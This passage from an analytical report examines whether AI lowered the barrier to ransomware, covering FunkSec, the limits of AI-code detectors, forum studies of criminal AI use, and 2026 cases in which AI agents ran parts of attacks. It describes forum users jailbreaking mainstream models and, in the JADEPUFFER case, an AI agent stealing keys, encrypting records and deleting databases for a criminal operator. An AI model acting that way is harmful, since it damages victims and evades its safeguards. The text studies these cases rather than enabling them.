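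Code that people and AI wrote together is harder to recognise than code AI wrote alone. Xu and colleagues tested existing file-level detectors, using a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best scored between 0.945 and 0.963 on files an LLM had written from scratch. When the LLM had only changed or filled in parts of a human's file, the scores fell to 0.647 and 0.565. A beginner who pastes chatbot answers into their own program produces this kind of mixture.

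Detailed comments are also a less reliable sign of AI use than they seem. *From Observation to Explanation* (2026) examined features that separate AI-written code from human code, and found that only the ratio of comments to code worked for individual functions in all eight of its test set-ups. But older models commented less than humans, while modern ones commented more. Heavy commenting therefore points to AI only if FunkSec used a model that comments heavily, and nobody knows for certain which model it used.

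Djire (2026), in *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, tested three dedicated detectors and eight general-purpose LLMs on short programs in C++, Java and Python. Two of the detectors labelled almost everything as AI-written, so they scored 50% on an evenly split test. The best LLM, GPT-5-mini, was right between 76% and 96% of the time, depending on which AI had written the code. Djire then told the LLMs to look first at comments, names, keywords and libraries, which is roughly how a human analyst might begin. This reduced GPT-5-mini's accuracy to between 43% and 77% but improved Claude Sonnet 5's. The test included only 18 human-written programs and no Rust code.

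These error rates do not apply directly to Check Point Research's judgement, because the detectors in these studies analysed only the code, whereas Check Point Research compared the comments with the group's other writing. That comparison is sensible, but none of the three studies measured how often it misleads.

### What would settle the question

RUSI's *Beyond the Hype*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, cites leaked internal chats in which members of BlackBasta, another ransomware group, discussed using ChatGPT for phishing, checking stolen email addresses and debugging tools that keep an attacker's access to a computer. Similar logs from FunkSec could show which parts of the encryptor its developer requested from an AI and how much the developer changed them afterwards.

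An AI company's account records could also show whether AI helped write the tools. Researchers already have FunkSec's source file, so a provider could search its stored conversations for matching code. This would work only if the provider had kept the conversations, and a model running on the developer's own computer would leave no records with a provider. Police who seized that computer might find chat histories or successive drafts of the program.

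Check Point could add to the evidence without a leak or an arrest by publishing its researchers' exchange with the ransomware's architect. It is unclear from Shykevich's summary whether the architect used AI for a few functions or for nearly everything.

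## Does the case show that AI lowers the barrier to cybercrime?

The barrier to entry for a crime is the skill, money, access or contacts that a person needs before they can commit it. Check Point Research presented FunkSec as evidence that AI lowers this barrier. Written out in steps, its argument is roughly this:

1. FunkSec's operators had little technical skill.
2. They still produced working malware and improved it quickly.
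3. They managed this because AI helped them.
4. So AI lets unskilled people commit crimes that would otherwise be beyond them.

Kaspersky drew much the same conclusion as Check Point. Bitdefender agreed that AI makes it easier to enter the business, but did not think AI made this group remarkable. All three companies sell protection against malware, and reports of amateurs using AI help them sell it. This interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it does make their agreement weak evidence for it.

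### Unskilled people with working tools?

The best evidence of inexperience concerns El_farado, the group's promoter. According to Shykevich, the ransomware's architect at least understood programming. So the case better fits the weaker claim that AI helps people who understand software but can't write much of it themselves.

The tools worked only some of the time. New versions came quickly, with less than four weeks between the prototype's upload and version 1.5, but some of that speed probably came from skipping tests, which doesn't require AI.

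The argument that this case shows AI lowers the barrier to cybercrime is weakest where it assumes that FunkSec needed AI. AI probably helped write the encryptor, but the group may have been able to write it without AI.

### What FunkSec could have done without AI

Criminals could get ransomware without writing it long before chatbots existed. They could reuse other people's code, as FunkSec partly did, or rent a finished program. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, describe how sellers of hard-to-use criminal tools began to offer them with technical support as a service. Some groups now specialise in breaking into systems and selling the access. Others rent out botnets (networks of hijacked computers).

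An incident from 2023 shows how easy it had become for people with the right contacts to swap one encryptor for another. According to Red Piranha's *Threat Intelligence Report Jun 9 Jun 15 2026* (2026), an affiliate tried to run LockBit's ransomware on a victim's network, found it blocked and switched to another program, 3AM.

FunkSec may not have had contacts in established groups, which have little reason to trust a newcomer who asks basic questions on a public forum. Antivirus companies have had time to study leaked ransomware code, whereas most antivirus engines missed FunkSec's version 1.5 at first. FunkSec also wanted to sell ransomware under its own name, which is hard to do with a program that anyone can download.

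Without AI, FunkSec could probably still have encrypted files and run a leak site, but offering its own product would have been harder. AI may have made up for the group's lack of contacts and reputation as much as for its lack of skill.

### Four parts of the barrier

Besides a working encryptor, a ransomware group needs access to victims' systems, a way to collect money, and enough of a reputation that victims and affiliates take it seriously.

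AI plausibly lowered the barrier most by helping FunkSec write its encryptor. Even there the gain was limited, because the program often failed and Gen found a way to decrypt the files for free.

The evidence that AI helped FunkSec get into victims' systems is much weaker. Zezula reports that the group used AI for phishing templates, but nobody has traced a FunkSec break-in to one of them. FunkSec did not need AI to recycle old leaks or break into poorly secured websites.

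AI does not seem to have helped FunkSec get paid either, judging by the group's tiny known income. A chatbot can't make a victim believe that an unknown group will restore the files, even if it writes a clear ransom demand.

AI made it easier for FunkSec to get noticed, since the faked recording of Trump and Netanyahu, the criminal chatbot and the boasts about AI gave journalists something to write about. The long victim list probably mattered more, though. FunkSec posted nearly all of its December victims' names before the first known sample of the finished AI-assisted encryptor appeared, so the encryptor can't explain most of the ranking that made the group famous.

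### What beginners on the forums got from AI

One group's history can't show whether AI helps beginners in general. Hughes and colleagues looked for an answer in CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They searched it for AI-related words and kept the 97,895 matching discussion threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025.

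Software sorted these threads by topic, and two researchers then read and coded 3,203 of them by hand. They drew 300 at random across forums and dates and another 300 from across the topics, and an LLM picked out the other 2,603 as relevant to AI-assisted coding. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

The LLM also marked 106 threads as ones where someone described AI helping them past an obstacle. This would have directly measured a falling barrier, but the researchers found the LLM's detailed labels almost always wrong and did not use them. Their conclusions therefore depend on their own reading of the threads, without a count of successes and failures.

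Hughes and colleagues found that low-skilled users gained little. People asked for free access to "dark AI" products such as WormGPT and speculated about them at length, but the researchers saw no significant evidence that beginners used them successfully to learn or to build working tools. The apparent developers of one such product admitted that it was only ChatGPT without restrictions. Beginners did better with ready-made scripts for attacks. Many also wanted the company of other hackers, which a chatbot doesn't provide.

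People who could already program found ordinary chatbots useful for routine work, much as they had used search engines and cheat sheets. Several warned that a user who doesn't understand the code can't tell which part is broken or what to ask the AI to fix. FunkSec's architect falls somewhere between the experienced programmers and the users who don't understand the code.

The safety restrictions on mainstream models also made misuse harder. From late 2024, forum users complained that jailbreaks, the tricks for getting around these restrictions, were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Many reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek was less strict.

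In a later addition, the researchers extended their data to 10 July 2026 and read 575 threads from the larger collection. From January 2026, forum members began using Anthropic's Claude widely for coding, mostly to write ordinary software that a criminal business needs. The researchers concluded that it still worked well only for people who were already skilled, and beginners complained that they got nothing useful from it. Many users announced a finished AI-assisted project and then complained that they couldn't make money from it. FunkSec also had trouble making money.

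The study covers only forums that anyone can join, so it provides little evidence about closed groups. People who succeed with AI may also keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that real success would have produced a trade in tools and guides, and they found no sign of one for attack software. This is a good argument against widespread success among beginners, but a few successful groups would not create a market that researchers could see.

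On the forums they studied, the researchers found people advertising products as written with AI, and judged those products fairly trivial. FunkSec's ransomware could have been among them, but the researchers do not name the forums, so there is no way to check.

### Business models or technology?

Lyne and MacColl, writing for RUSI, argue that new business models have changed ransomware more than new technology has. In their account, criminals keep using whatever works and innovate mainly when their profits fall. When ransomware took off in the late 2010s, it relied on many elements that had been common in banking malware for nearly a decade. Gangs changed their business model by switching their targets from individuals to organisations that could pay more, dividing the work among specialists, taking payment in cryptocurrency, and building brands that victims would trust in a negotiation.

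Lyne and MacColl also doubt that easier break-ins would change much, because ransomware groups already have access to more victims than they need. When the group Cl0p exploited a flaw in the file-transfer software MOVEit, it obtained data on over a thousand victims at once and seems to have had trouble managing them all.

Lyne and MacColl give good reasons to doubt that AI has transformed ransomware. FunkSec's record supports part of their argument, since the group listed many victims but earned very little. But the argument mainly concerns established criminals who already have a profitable method. Newcomers have no such method, so they have more reason to try AI, and it could still bring more people into the business.

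They expect AI to matter more once the data has been stolen. Ransomware groups collect huge, disordered databases and often lack the time or the English to search them. A group called FulcrumSec has already used an LLM to search a victim's data for anything that would give it leverage in negotiations. In March 2026, a criminal marketplace called Leak Bazaar opened to sell data taken in ransomware attacks. FunkSec sold its stolen databases cheaply, so this kind of help might have been worth more to it than a better encryptor.

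### JADEPUFFER

FunkSec worked with the AI models of 2024, so its failures don't show that a beginner would fail with later ones. In two cases from 2026, attackers apparently used AI to carry out parts of the attack itself, which nobody has shown FunkSec doing.

The cloud-security company Sysdig gave the name JADEPUFFER to the operator behind an attack in late June 2026. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) called the attack the first documented case of "agentic ransomware". An AI agent is an LLM connected to software that runs its commands and returns the results, which lets it work through long tasks.

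The attack began with a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, on a server open to the internet. The agent searched that server for passwords and keys, then attacked a separate database server, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, left a ransom note and deleted entire databases. When a login to an administrator account it had created failed, the agent replaced the faulty code 31 seconds later. Clark counted more than 600 pieces of code and found plain-language explanations throughout, which people rarely write in code they will use only once.

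According to Clark in CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, a human still set up the operation, provided its servers and chose the victim. The agent logged in to the database with an administrator password that Sysdig never saw it steal. CyberScoop took this to mean that someone had obtained the password in an earlier break-in. If so, a human had already completed one of the hardest steps.

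RUSI goes further and says a human oversaw the attack at every stage. That is hard to reconcile with the 31-second repair, which left little time for a person to read the error and approve a fix.

The operator does not seem to have been an expert. In Scholes (2026), *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)*, Aaron Walton of the security company Expel says the operator behaved like an amateur. The agent created a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying. Walton adds that the operator failed to supply their own bitcoin address, but Clark is less certain. The address in the ransom note is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation, which an LLM could have reproduced from its training data, but it also belongs to an active wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin.

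If Walton is right about the operator, JADEPUFFER is better evidence for Check Point's conclusion than FunkSec is, because the AI did technical work during the attack that would once have needed a capable intruder. However, it is evidence about causing damage rather than about successful extortion, since an extortionist who can't restore the data has little to offer in return for payment.

Clark nevertheless concluded that the skill needed to run ransomware had dropped to "whatever it costs to run an agent". His conclusion leaves out the password, the servers and the choice of victim. The targets were also easy. Clark mentions planted text and a "jail" on the Langflow server, which suggests the server was a decoy, and the attack on the database server exploited a flaw known since 2021. Sysdig, like the other security companies, sells a defence against the threat it describes.

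The operator soon fixed the problem of the lost key. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, reported on 20 July that the operator had returned to the same Langflow server with a purpose-built encryptor. The new program encrypts files with AES and protects the key with RSA, the standard arrangement that FunkSec's prototype seems to have got wrong. The operator could therefore sell a working decryption key. Clark found no sign of stolen data or a leak site, and did not establish who wrote the program. The operator may have learned from the first attempt, bought the encryptor or had an AI write it.

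Beginners would benefit most from being able to buy a ready-made attack agent, a possibility Hughes and colleagues call a "crime-gang-in-a-box". ZeroFox, a threat-intelligence company, saw a surge of criminal chatbots and stolen AI accounts in the first half of 2026 but no packaged attack agents for sale. It considered the agents' output unreliable and likely to lead to extortion demands that don't work. Even so, it expected the next such campaign to come from an unknown or little-regarded group rather than one of the ten leading ones.

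### The 3AM attack on schools

In September 2026, an affiliate using 3AM ransomware attacked a group of UK schools. *37 Machines Encrypted in UK School AI-assisted Ransomware Attack* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the attacker compromised three networks and encrypted 37 machines. *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise* (Coker, 2026) adds that the losses included financial data.

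In *3AM Hits European Schools*, an investigation for Bitdefender, Baciu concluded that a person and an AI had shared the work. The main evidence is timing. When a command failed, the next attempt followed within 40 to 101 seconds, whether the attacker had changed one detail or rewritten the whole command. New tasks took minutes to begin. Baciu inferred that a person chose the tasks and an LLM handled the errors. One command also used the wrong port and login method for the schools' backup software, a mistake typical of an LLM working from memory.

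The timing pattern covers only nine retries, and someone with alternative commands ready could have kept a similar pace. Baciu had no access to the attacker's computer and could not identify the model. Baciu also could not rule out that a person had copied commands and results between a chatbot and the schools' network.

The AI may have helped most with linking the schools' separate Windows networks so that accounts from one could log in to another. A single wrong detail can make this fail, and Baciu thought the work suited an LLM because it can read an error and try again. If that interpretation is correct, the AI supplied some of the knowledge of an experienced Windows administrator.

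It is unclear how much of that knowledge the attacker already had, but they were probably not a beginner in FunkSec's position. 3AM had been in use since 2023, and the attacker had already obtained its encryptor and found a way into a school's network. The AI probably made it easier to spread through that network, rather than helping the attacker enter the ransomware business.
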